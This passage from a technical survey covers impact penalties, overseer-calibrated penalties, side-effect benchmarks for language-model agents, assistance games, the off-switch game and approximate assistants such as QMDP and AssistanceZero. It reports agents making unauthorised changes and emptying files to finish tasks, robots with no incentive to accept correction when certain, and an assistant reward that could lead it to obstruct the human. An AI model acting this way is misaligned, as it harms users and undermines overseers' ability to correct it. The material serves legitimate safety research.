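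The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. The observations it collected trained an autoencoder, a network that learns by trying to reconstruct its input. The autoencoder compressed each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned Q-values for this reward. Finally, the agent trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps in most levels, receiving a penalty whenever an action changed the auxiliary Q-value compared with doing nothing. The penalty's weight, λ, rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large.

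The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The last column describes an agent with a penalty on changed cells like the one Wainwright and Eckersley used.

| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of unpenalised agent's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
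| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, random spawners | 111% of unpenalised agent's | 39% | Usually no reward |

One arbitrary reward therefore removed between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of the side effects, even though nobody told the agent that green cells matter. This fits Turner and colleagues' explanation that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If they are right, the proxy needs to contain very little of the ideal.

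This conclusion calls for some caution. When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random combination of the pixels, side effects fell by 48 percent in the levels with spawners but only slightly in the other three. This suggests that some rewards don't work, or at least are too hard to learn. The results also depend on the levels. In a further set of runs on the first task, AUP with its default settings had just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 28 percent in the main comparison. All of these agents were tested on the eight levels they had trained on, except in some of the further runs, where side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

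SafeLife also counts only one kind of damage, which is visible on the board the autoencoder learned to compress. In the factory example, crushing the glasses didn't affect anything the robot's auxiliary rewards measured. SafeLife doesn't include damage like this, so tests in it can't show how often a single auxiliary reward would miss something important.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, because AUP had needed about five in an earlier gridworld. As they describe the set-up, the autoencoder still produced a single number in these runs, so the extra rewards could only be copies or rescaled versions of the first. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a more varied set of goals would help. Longer encodings allowed different rewards, but these were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects.

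It is also odd that AUP earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two tasks. A perfect learner could not gain task reward from an extra penalty, so the unpenalised agent must have had considerable training error. Turner and colleagues think the penalty may have guided learning in a useful direction. A better learning algorithm might remove that advantage, and AUP would then have to give up some reward to avoid side effects.

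### Objections to impact penalties

The SafeLife results bear on an objection Lindner and colleagues raised in 2021, that every action has a large impact in a chaotic world. A SafeLife agent disturbs moving patterns just by walking past them, because the cells around it freeze. AUP still worked in the levels with spawners. But Lindner and colleagues also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. A small network probably can't predict how one step will alter the board a hundred steps later, so the penalty leaves those changes out. An agent that could predict them might be heavily penalized for every step. Describing the world more coarsely would help, but an advanced system may need a detailed description to predict its effects at all.

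Lindner and colleagues object that inaction can be dangerous, and they recommend a safe default policy as a baseline. The experiments don't test the objection, because standing still is harmless in SafeLife and in nearly all of the gridworlds. They don't test the recommended baseline either.

To prevent harmful offsetting, they propose using a causal model of the task. The agent should not undo the effects of reaching its goal, but it may undo everything else. Rescuing the vase leaves it intact, so the agent shouldn't put it back on the belt. Opening the front door is only a step on the way to the shop, so the agent may close it. This would distinguish the two cases that the existing baselines couldn't handle, but it requires a correct causal model and a task with a clear end. They prefer it to Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done, because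 a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage.

Their complaint that impact penalties treat harmless and harmful changes alike is harder to answer. One reply is to have the agent ask a person when the penalty is high, instead of deducting the penalty from its reward. An agent running the chemical plant could then ask whether releasing oxygen is acceptable. People would have to make the distinction that the proxy misses, which would take more of their time the more often harmless changes received high penalties.

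Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty with weight λ can be equivalent to a limit on total impact, where λ has the value that makes the agent respect the limit. A designer may find it easier to choose the limit than λ.

### Adjusting the weight from observed violations

Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, takes a similar approach. The designer chooses an acceptable average loss α, and the program adjusts λ to meet it. At each step the agent picks the action a that maximises

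U(s, a) − λ Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

U is the agent's own score for the action, a₀ is a cautious baseline action, and each qᵢ is one overseer's score. The overseers' scores replace AUP's Q-values. The penalty still uses absolute differences, so it also penalizes the agent for an action the overseers score higher than the baseline.

If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then after n steps

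average loss ≤ α + [ (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / n

where λ₀ is the initial weight, η is the step size of the updates, and λ* is the weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action. The proof is short. Each update changes λ by η times the loss minus α, so the total change in λ shows exactly how far the average loss is from α. And λ can never rise more than one step above λ*, because up there the agent takes only baseline actions, which cause no loss, and λ falls again. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ* = 1, the bound is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.051 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

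The guarantee requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that a high enough λ brings the losses down to an acceptable level. Overman and Bayati prove that a system is eventually safe for a finite set of situations under two conditions. The baseline action must always have zero loss, and at least one overseer must score each other action differently from the baseline. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no λ will stop the agent from taking it.

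Weak overseers are a problem even when they meet the condition. Suppose a harmful action is worth 6 points more to the agent than the baseline. A λ of 3 is enough if the overseers' scores differ by 2 points in total, but λ has to reach 60 if they differ by 0.1. With the settings above, λ would take 32 fully harmful steps to reach 3 and 632 to reach 60.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each covering a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was whichever option had the fewest ethical violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

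| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates are close to their targets, though the rate at α = 0.05 is slightly over, which the bound allows in such short runs. In the first game, an α of 0.15 cut violations by about two-fifths without clearly reducing reward. In the second game, every setting reduced reward by at least a fifth.

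The guarantee covers only measured violations. Here Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the agent and the model that labelled the violations. If it failed to recognise half of all deceptions, a measured rate of 5 percent would mean a true rate of 10 percent, and λ would fall after each missed deception as if no violation had occurred. Random labelling errors average out over time, but Overman and Bayati's analysis shows that a consistent bias does not. The loss also counts only avoidable violations, so it is zero when the agent picks the least bad of several bad options. Because the loss is a count, it can exceed 1, which the theorem doesn't allow. That would loosen the bound only in short runs.

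It is also unclear how much the overseers contributed. The program had to label every option in advance to find the baseline, so it could simply have taken the highest-scoring option among those with the fewest violations. Overman and Bayati compared their method only with an agent that chose at random among those options and with one that had no penalty.

They compared it with ordinary AUP, which has a fixed λ, in a gridworld where the agent harms animals by walking through their cells. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter. At similar violation rates of about 23 percent, the method with an adjustable λ earned a total reward of 70, and ordinary AUP earned 62. But the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many. In two sample walks of 70 steps each, the adjustable agent did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and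 slightly more overall.

### Side effects of language-model agents

There is very little evidence on large models. Overman and Bayati's penalty compares overseers' opinions of an action rather than measuring what the agent could still achieve afterwards. No published experiment seems to have applied AUP or relative reachability in their original forms to a language-model agent. The most similar method may be POLAR, a program that blocks an agent's actions if they are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions it among other safeguards.

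Researchers have begun to measure side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes, and a program flags any other change the agent makes. This avoids the difficulties with baselines, but someone has to write a list for every task. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In many of these runs, the request was ambiguous and the model guessed instead of asking, for example when it was told to forward Alice's email and she had sent two with the same subject. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

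Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates for coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench*. In one task, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without duplicating them. The agent achieves this by emptying the first file. Four leading models completed 95.1 percent of the tasks, but only 37.0 percent without causing the harm the test looked for. These figures don't show how often coding agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues had a language model reword each request until an agent did the task and caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples.

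Neither benchmark has been used to test an impact penalty, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests a simpler remedy, adding a confirmation policy to the prompt. This reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't simulate a full conversation with the user after a clarifying question, so this drop could be smaller in practice, when the user can answer and the agent can continue.

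## The cost of computing the best assistant

A confirmation policy is a rule, written in advance, for when an agent should check with its user. An assistance game doesn't need one, because an assistant that maximises the user's reward will ask whenever the answer is worth the delay.

In the full definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the shared reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. θ and the starting state are drawn from a prior that both players know. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Each pair of actions then leads to the next state with known probabilities.

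Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use cooking as an example. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. On each turn, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They get a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

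### The best pair and the best response

The best pair of policies is the one with the highest reward when the human and the robot can agree on everything before the human learns θ. The Bayes-optimal assistant is instead the robot's best response to a given model of the human.

The office-supplies example shows how the two can differ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that the human acts as if there were no robot. That human would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. A robot that sees two paperclips therefore concludes that θ is 0.75 on average and makes 90 more.

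This works badly when θ is close to 0.5. If θ is 0.51, the 92 paperclips are worth about 46.9. If the human made one of each item instead, the human's own items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot would then make 50 of each, and the total value would be 51. In the best pair, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because 92 of either item are then worth less than 51. The average total value is 51.5 if the robot ignores what the human made, 69 if both players behave as IRL assumes, and 69.3 with the best pair.

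*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example where the difference is much larger. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the human and the robot will add one each. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns A a probability of 20 percent. A human who ignores the robot always starts at the side when they want A, and half the time when they want B. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of A only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and the robot completes B. It also completes B if the human starts on top, so a human who wants A cannot get it.

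In the best pair, people who want B always start on top, so a block at the side can only mean A, and everyone gets the shape they want. But the robot relies on that signal, and with people who ignore the robot, it builds the right shape only 60 percent of the time, because half of those who want B start at the side and get A. The IRL robot builds the right shape 80 percent of the time with the same people. Which robot is better depends on how people behave, and more computing power would not reveal how they behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both players, but they suggest that the best pair could help train people to be better teachers.

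### Why the ideal assistant accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan that is worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the human knows U and stops the plan exactly when it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

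Questions have value for the same reason. In the office-supplies example, a robot that has seen nothing expects a payoff of 50, while one that knows θ expects about 67.8. The first robot should therefore ask for θ if asking lowers its payoff by less than 17.8.

This incentive weakens when people make mistakes. If the human decides correctly with probability q, waiting in the example is worth 10q − 4, so the robot does better by acting immediately when q is below 0.6. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to wait for anyone who might wrongly stop it. Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong will also ignore people who know better, which is specification error because the fault is in the robot's prior.

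### From two players to one planner

Bernstein and colleagues prove that controlling two agents with private observations is NEXP-complete by using a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles can be neighbours. The game randomly picks two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and they lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. They are certain to avoid losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid about a million cells wide, 80 coin flips are enough to pick the positions, but each policy has to specify about 10^12 tiles.

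The proof relies on both agents receiving private information during the game. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ and instructs both agents. The human's best action depends on θ, so the coordinator gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". If the human prepares tomatoes, the coordinator knows they want soup.

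The coordinator can plan using only the current state and its belief about θ. It therefore faces a POMDP, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. This is exponentially easier than the general two-agent problem, but the coordinator still has far too many instructions to choose from. If A_H and A_R are the sets of human and robot actions and Θ is the set of possible rewards, the number of options at each step is

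|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

With 5 human actions, 10 possible rewards and 5 robot actions, this is 5^10 × 5, or about 49 million. Each additional possible reward multiplies it by five.

### Choosing the human's action one reward at a time

Malik and colleagues remove the exponential factor without losing optimality. Like standard POMDP methods, theirs works backwards from the last step and builds conditional plans for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of an action to take now and, for each possible human action h, a plan σₕ to follow next. V(s; σ) is the expected reward of following σ from hidden state s, which includes θ.

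For a given plan σ, the coordinator wants the decision rule with the highest expected value. That value is a sum over the possible rewards:

Σ b(θ) × (value of the rule's action for θ, if θ is the true reward)

where b(θ) is the probability of θ. Since σ already determines how the robot will react to each human action, each term depends only on the action that the rule lists for that θ. The coordinator can therefore maximise the terms separately. With 10 rewards and 5 actions, it has to calculate 50 values in each world state instead of comparing 9.8 million rules.

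This would not work if the robot's reactions were not yet fixed, because changing what the human does when they want soup would change what the robot infers from seeing tomatoes. The terms would therefore depend on one another.

The best entry for each θ is also the action that a rational human who knows θ and the robot's plan would choose. The human's Q-value for action h is

Q(s, h; σ) = Σ P(s′ | s, h, σ) V(s′; σₕ)

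where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from the value of what follows. In Malik and colleagues' modified version, it is

V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max over h of Q(s, h; σ)

Planning now means choosing among 5 robot actions at each step instead of 49 million combinations. The robot then picks the plan with the highest average V under its belief.

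In the solution to the cooking task, the robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. The person's choice signals which meal they want, although nobody programmed this signal. If there are two turns, the pair can still make the sandwich after the person does nothing for one turn, because they can prepare four units in total and a sandwich needs only three.

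The modified update can also handle people who make mistakes. The program averages the Q-values, weighted by the probability that the person takes each action, instead of taking the maximum over h. This works for any human model in which these probabilities depend only on the Q-values, such as Boltzmann rationality. The calculation still assumes that the person knows how the robot will respond, which real users of a new assistant often don't.

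Malik and colleagues compared the two updates on cooking tasks with two ingredients. With three recipes, exact planning took 395 seconds with the standard update and 0.11 seconds with theirs. With four or more recipes, the standard update ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB, while theirs solved a task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

### What remains hard

The number of conditional plans still grows with the modified update. With five actions for each player, there are 5 plans that last one step, 15,625 that last two and about 4.7 × 10^21 that last three, because every plan needs a continuation for each human action. The program can discard plans that are never the best, but this doesn't always save enough computation. When Malik and colleagues added a third ingredient, their method took five seconds, while the standard one failed to finish in two hours. Both methods scaled much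 worse with the number of ingredients, which are also the players' actions, than with the number of recipes.

Planning is hard even if the human's behaviour is fixed and the robot only has to respond to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves that helping a person with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. The paper also studies a more restricted problem in which the assistant offers one helpful action at each step. In that problem, a simple policy that doesn't plan ahead has near-optimal regret, where regret measures how much worse the policy does than an assistant that knows the goal.

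Large numbers of goals cause a separate problem. The Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has more than 10^400 possible goals, so a computer could not even store a probability for each.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a class of games that avoid most of this difficulty. In these games, each goal has its own set of best first actions, with no overlap between goals, and the human loses no reward by using them as signals. The human's first action then reveals the goal, and the rest of the game is an ordinary MDP. The block-building example qualifies. But the condition requires at least as many human actions as goals, so a game with 5 human actions and 10 possible goals cannot meet it.

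### Repeated one-step games

Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi ask how much reward an efficient algorithm can guarantee if a human and an assistant have to learn to cooperate. In their model, published in July 2026, the two players repeat a one-step game many times. In each round, the human sees a new preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only this action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

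They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most over all the rounds. If the average regret per round falls to zero, the players eventually earn at least a fraction α of what that pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi give efficient algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve it for a larger α unless RP equals NP. RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and with a limited chance of wrongly answering no.

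The proof that 63 percent is the limit uses the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best coverage. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi turn each coverage problem into an assistance game. The elements become preferences, and the sets become the assistant's actions. The human has k buttons that only send a signal. The reward is 1 if the assistant picks a set that contains the human's preference.

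For example, suppose there are six equally likely preferences and two buttons. The assistant can take action A, which satisfies preferences 1, 2, 3 and 4, action B, which satisfies 1, 2 and 5, or action C, which satisfies 3, 4 and 6. With two buttons, the assistant can use at most two of these actions. If it links one button to B and the other to C, the human can always press a button that satisfies their preference. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means choosing the two sets that cover the most preferences, so an algorithm that always came within 30 percent of the best pair would also solve the coverage problem better than Feige's limit allows.

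The same example shows why 63 percent is achievable. Linking a button to B satisfies three preferences if neither button does anything yet, but only one more, preference 5, if the other button already leads to A. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. In the general game, an assistant policy is a set of pairs, one for each human action, that link the action to a response. If the human chooses the best action available, the reward is the highest reward among these pairs, and this maximum is also submodular.

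The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the assistant can divide each response among several actions, then randomly converts the fractions into definite choices. This second step can lose up to 37 percent of the reward. Suppose each of ten human actions has a weight of 0.1 on a response that would satisfy a preference. The weights add up to 1, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. If the algorithm then makes each choice independently, the chance that none of the ten choices satisfies the preference is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With more actions and smaller weights, this chance approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent.

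In the actual game nobody controls both players, so the human runs this algorithm and follows the human's policy from each pair of policies it produces. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each human action earns the most. It has to learn again whenever the human's policy changes, so Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi design the human's algorithm to change policies rarely.

The total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, so that the human can announce each new policy, the bound grows with the square root of T instead. A bound is useful only once it falls below the largest possible reward. With five actions per player and the unstated constant set to 1, this takes more than 200 billion rounds for the first bound and about 80 million for the second. Actual learning could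 be much faster, and Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi note that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

The hardness result also matters little for small games. With 5 human actions, 5 assistant actions and 10 equally likely preferences, there are only 3,125 assistant policies, and a computer can find the best one by checking 156,250 rewards. A game of this size is therefore easy to solve, at least when it lasts only one step, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction gives it 49 million options. With 20 human actions instead of 5, there are about 95 trillion policies.

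### What the one-step model leaves out

A real assistant usually helps with one goal over many steps, and its early actions affect what it can do later. In the repeated game, only what the players have learned carries over between rounds, so the assistant never has to decide whether to block a corridor now or wait until it knows where the person is going. It also has no private information, although a real assistant may know things that its user doesn't.

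The assistant in the model sees the exact reward after every round. This removes much of the alignment problem, because real assistants usually get only indirect evidence of whether they have helped, such as a rating or a complaint. The guarantee also applies only when the human follows a particular algorithm.

Preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is assumed to be fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi prove that this assumption is necessary. Suppose there are ten preferences and nine buttons, and each new preference can depend on what the players did before. The best fixed pair can satisfy at least 90 percent of the preferences, but some sequences limit any learners to satisfying 50 percent on average, which is less than 63 percent of what that pair satisfies. Real preferences can change in response to an assistant, though perhaps not in the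 worst possible way.

Finally, the model assumes that the human always knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they want, and finds that an assistant that ignores this learning can leave them worse off than having no assistant.

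## Approximate assistants and their measured performance

Planning over every belief an assistant might reach is too expensive outside small problems, so practical assistants plan with something simpler. One old shortcut is QMDP, which some researchers call hindsight optimisation. It assumes that the assistant will know the person's goal for certain after the next step. From then on the problem is an ordinary MDP, so a program can compute Q-values for each goal separately and average them:

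Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

Here b(θ) is the probability of goal θ, and Q_θ(s, a) is the Q-value of action a for an assistant that knows the goal is θ. With ten possible goals, the program solves ten MDPs instead of planning over beliefs.

Suppose a robot has a parcel for one of two rooms, which are equally likely. A right delivery earns 10, a wrong one earns −10, asking carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Delivering now is worth 0 on average. QMDP values waiting at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because it assumes the robot will know the right room one step later. It values asking at only 8.5, because under that assumption the robot would learn the room anyway by waiting. So the robot waits. If nobody says anything, its belief and all three values stay the same, and it waits forever. The Bayes-optimal robot asks immediately and earns 8.5.

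QMDP valued asking correctly but overvalued waiting, which is worth at most 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.1. Its values are upper bounds, because knowing the goal can't reduce the reward a planner can obtain. Like an upper bound on empowerment, they can be highest for an option that is worth nothing.

How much this matters depends on how often people reveal their goals without being asked. If the person names the room with probability p on each step, waiting is worth 9.5p / (0.05 + 0.95p). This exceeds 8.5 when p is above about 0.3, so QMDP's choice to wait is then correct. If p is 1, QMDP's values for waiting and asking are both exact.

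### Robot arms with a joystick

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) used QMDP for a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. They argue that the method suits this task because the person supplies input constantly, so the robot learns about the goal without acting specifically to gather information. A robot that did so would move the hand to where the person's inputs for different objects would differ most, which would probably be frustrating. In Du and colleagues' grid of blocks, by contrast, one wrong move could make the person stop, and the assistant would then get no more evidence.

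The usual alternative was to predict a single goal and help only once confidence in the prediction was high. A QMDP robot can help sooner. If a canteen, a block and a cup are all in front of the hand, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot leaves the choice to the person.

Ten people picked up these three objects with each method. They were faster with QMDP and used the joysticks less. Even so, they leaned towards the older method, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older method) to 7 (prefer QMDP). With so few people, this preference was not statistically significant. One person said of the QMDP robot, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

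Opinions of QMDP were better on a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people steer a fork to one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The older method's confidence was high enough for it to help only 31 percent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping. By then, people had usually finished the hardest part, which was turning the fork to point downwards. With QMDP they succeeded more often and finished sooner, and they ranked it above the older method, although they again felt less in control.

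In the feeding task, when the camera slightly misjudged where a bite was, people tried to correct the fork's position and the robot kept moving it back. A better planner would not fix this specification error, because the bite's true position was not among the robot's candidate goals. Even a Bayes-optimal assistant with the same prior could have kept moving the fork back.

These experiments compared QMDP with simpler methods and with direct or fully automatic control. They show that QMDP was useful, but they don't show how much reward it lost compared with the Bayes-optimal assistant.

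### One round of best responses

QMDP assumes that the goal will become clear but doesn't account for how the person might make it clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, extends the approximation to two players who take this into account. Its running example is the block-building task from the previous section. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The initial probability of A is 20 percent. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

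The algorithm works through four imagined players, each responding to the one before:

1. A person who ignores the robot starts at the side if they want A, and in either place if they want B.
2. A robot that expects this person gives A a probability of only one third after a block at the side. Adding another block at the side is then worth 0.67 on average, and adding one on top is worth 1.33. The robot usually chooses the top, but makes occasional mistakes, like a Boltzmann-rational person. With its rationality parameter set to 1, it chooses the side 34 percent of the time.
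3. A person who anticipates that robot compares their own options. If they want B, starting on top is worth 1.76 and starting at the side is worth 1.32. If they want A, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24.
4. The robot that actually acts expects this second person. It concludes that a block at the side means A and a block on top means B.

The signal depends on the robot's mistakes in the second step. A robot that always chose its best action would complete B wherever the person started, so someone who wanted B would have no reason to avoid the side, and the signal would be ambiguous.

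The solution is exactly optimal under the two conditions from the previous section: each goal has its own best first actions, and using them to signal the goal loses no reward. No pair can earn more reward than one in which the robot knows the goal from the start, and under these conditions the players earn exactly that amount whatever the goal is. QMDP's optimistic assumption is then true, because the person's first action removes all uncertainty about the goal.

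Once the Q-values for known goals are available, the running time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by each player's number of actions. With 10 goals and five actions per player, there are 250 combinations. The algorithm also checks the conditions and reports when they fail. The theorem doesn't cover problems where the person can narrow the goals down to a few but not to one.

The theorem also assumes that people are almost perfectly rational. In the example, if the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 20 to 95 percent. With β = 2, the probability reaches only 42 percent, so the robot still builds B. The paper tests the method only by calculation on this one task, so it is unclear whether real people would send the signals the robot expects.

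### Building houses in Minecraft

The one-round method needs at least as many human actions as goals, so it can't be used for the Minecraft building game in the 2025 paper *AssistanceZero*. In the game, a person and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a plan that only the person can see. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions but over 10^400 possible houses, each of which is a possible goal, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Both players receive 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

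The researchers first fixed a human model, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but without the plan, its assistant was no help.

The researchers think the reward was too noisy. It depends partly on what the human does, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about where the next block goes is sometimes wrong and loses a point. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the assistant most readily learns to stop building. This is training error, because better policies existed for the same reward and human model.

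The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

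- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The reward head predicts the goal, as a probability for each of ten block types at every location.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The reward head makes it possible to handle so many goals because it needs only 11,000 numbers to cover 1,100 locations with ten block types. These numbers leave out relationships between locations, such as that the walls are probably either all brick or all wood. The effect of this loss is limited because the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at its own location, and the network revises all the probabilities whenever the person acts.

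The assistant chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step of a simulation, the search picks an action with a high estimated value or one it has rarely tried. It then samples a human response from the human-action head, computes the new state, and estimates the reward with the reward head. When the search reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds that situation, estimates the remaining reward with the value head, and uses the total estimated reward to update the values of the earlier actions.

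The program ran 100 simulations per action in training. It trained the policy head to match the search's choices and the other three heads to match what happened, including the true plan, which is available during training. Because the search includes the person's future actions and what they would reveal, it can in principle distinguish information that is worth waiting for from information that isn't, which QMDP can't do.

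The table gives results for assistants working with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set. "Human actions" is the number of blocks the human placed or removed.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

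With the assistant, the human did 21 percent less work and more of the house got built. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search helped by improving what the network learned during training. Without the memory layers, which carry information from one step to the next, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

These figures don't measure how close AssistanceZero comes to the Bayes-optimal assistant, because nobody can compute that assistant for a game of this size. AssistanceZero also has no guarantee, unlike the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi.

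### Rewarding only the assistant's own work

The best PPO variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which removed the noise from the human's actions. The researchers warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by keeping the human from building.

If a house needs ten more blocks, the shared reward gives the pair 10 whoever places them. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks earns 5 when the two share the work equally and 10 when it does everything, so it could gain by getting in the person's way. An assistant that builds 7 percent of a house has little opportunity to do this. A more capable one trained on the same reward might have plenty, so better training could make the outcome worse. This fault is an approximation error, because the designers replaced the shared reward with one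 that was easier to learn from.

### The human model is a second proxy

Training needs millions of steps of human behaviour, far more than real people could provide, so it relies on a model of that behaviour. The ideal assistant would respond to how people really behave, but if the human model is wrong, even a perfect solution to the game is optimal only for the modelled behaviour.

The researchers compared eight models. Two learned to build houses well by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others learned to imitate five people from recordings of sessions in which the person built alone, sessions with an expert human assistant, or both. The last three use a method called piKL, which adds tree search to each imitation model to find rewarding actions that stay close to what people tend to do.

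In the table, prediction error is each model's cross-entropy on the actions of real people working with an assistant, which is lower when the model gave those actions higher probabilities. The other columns show how much of a house each model built alone.

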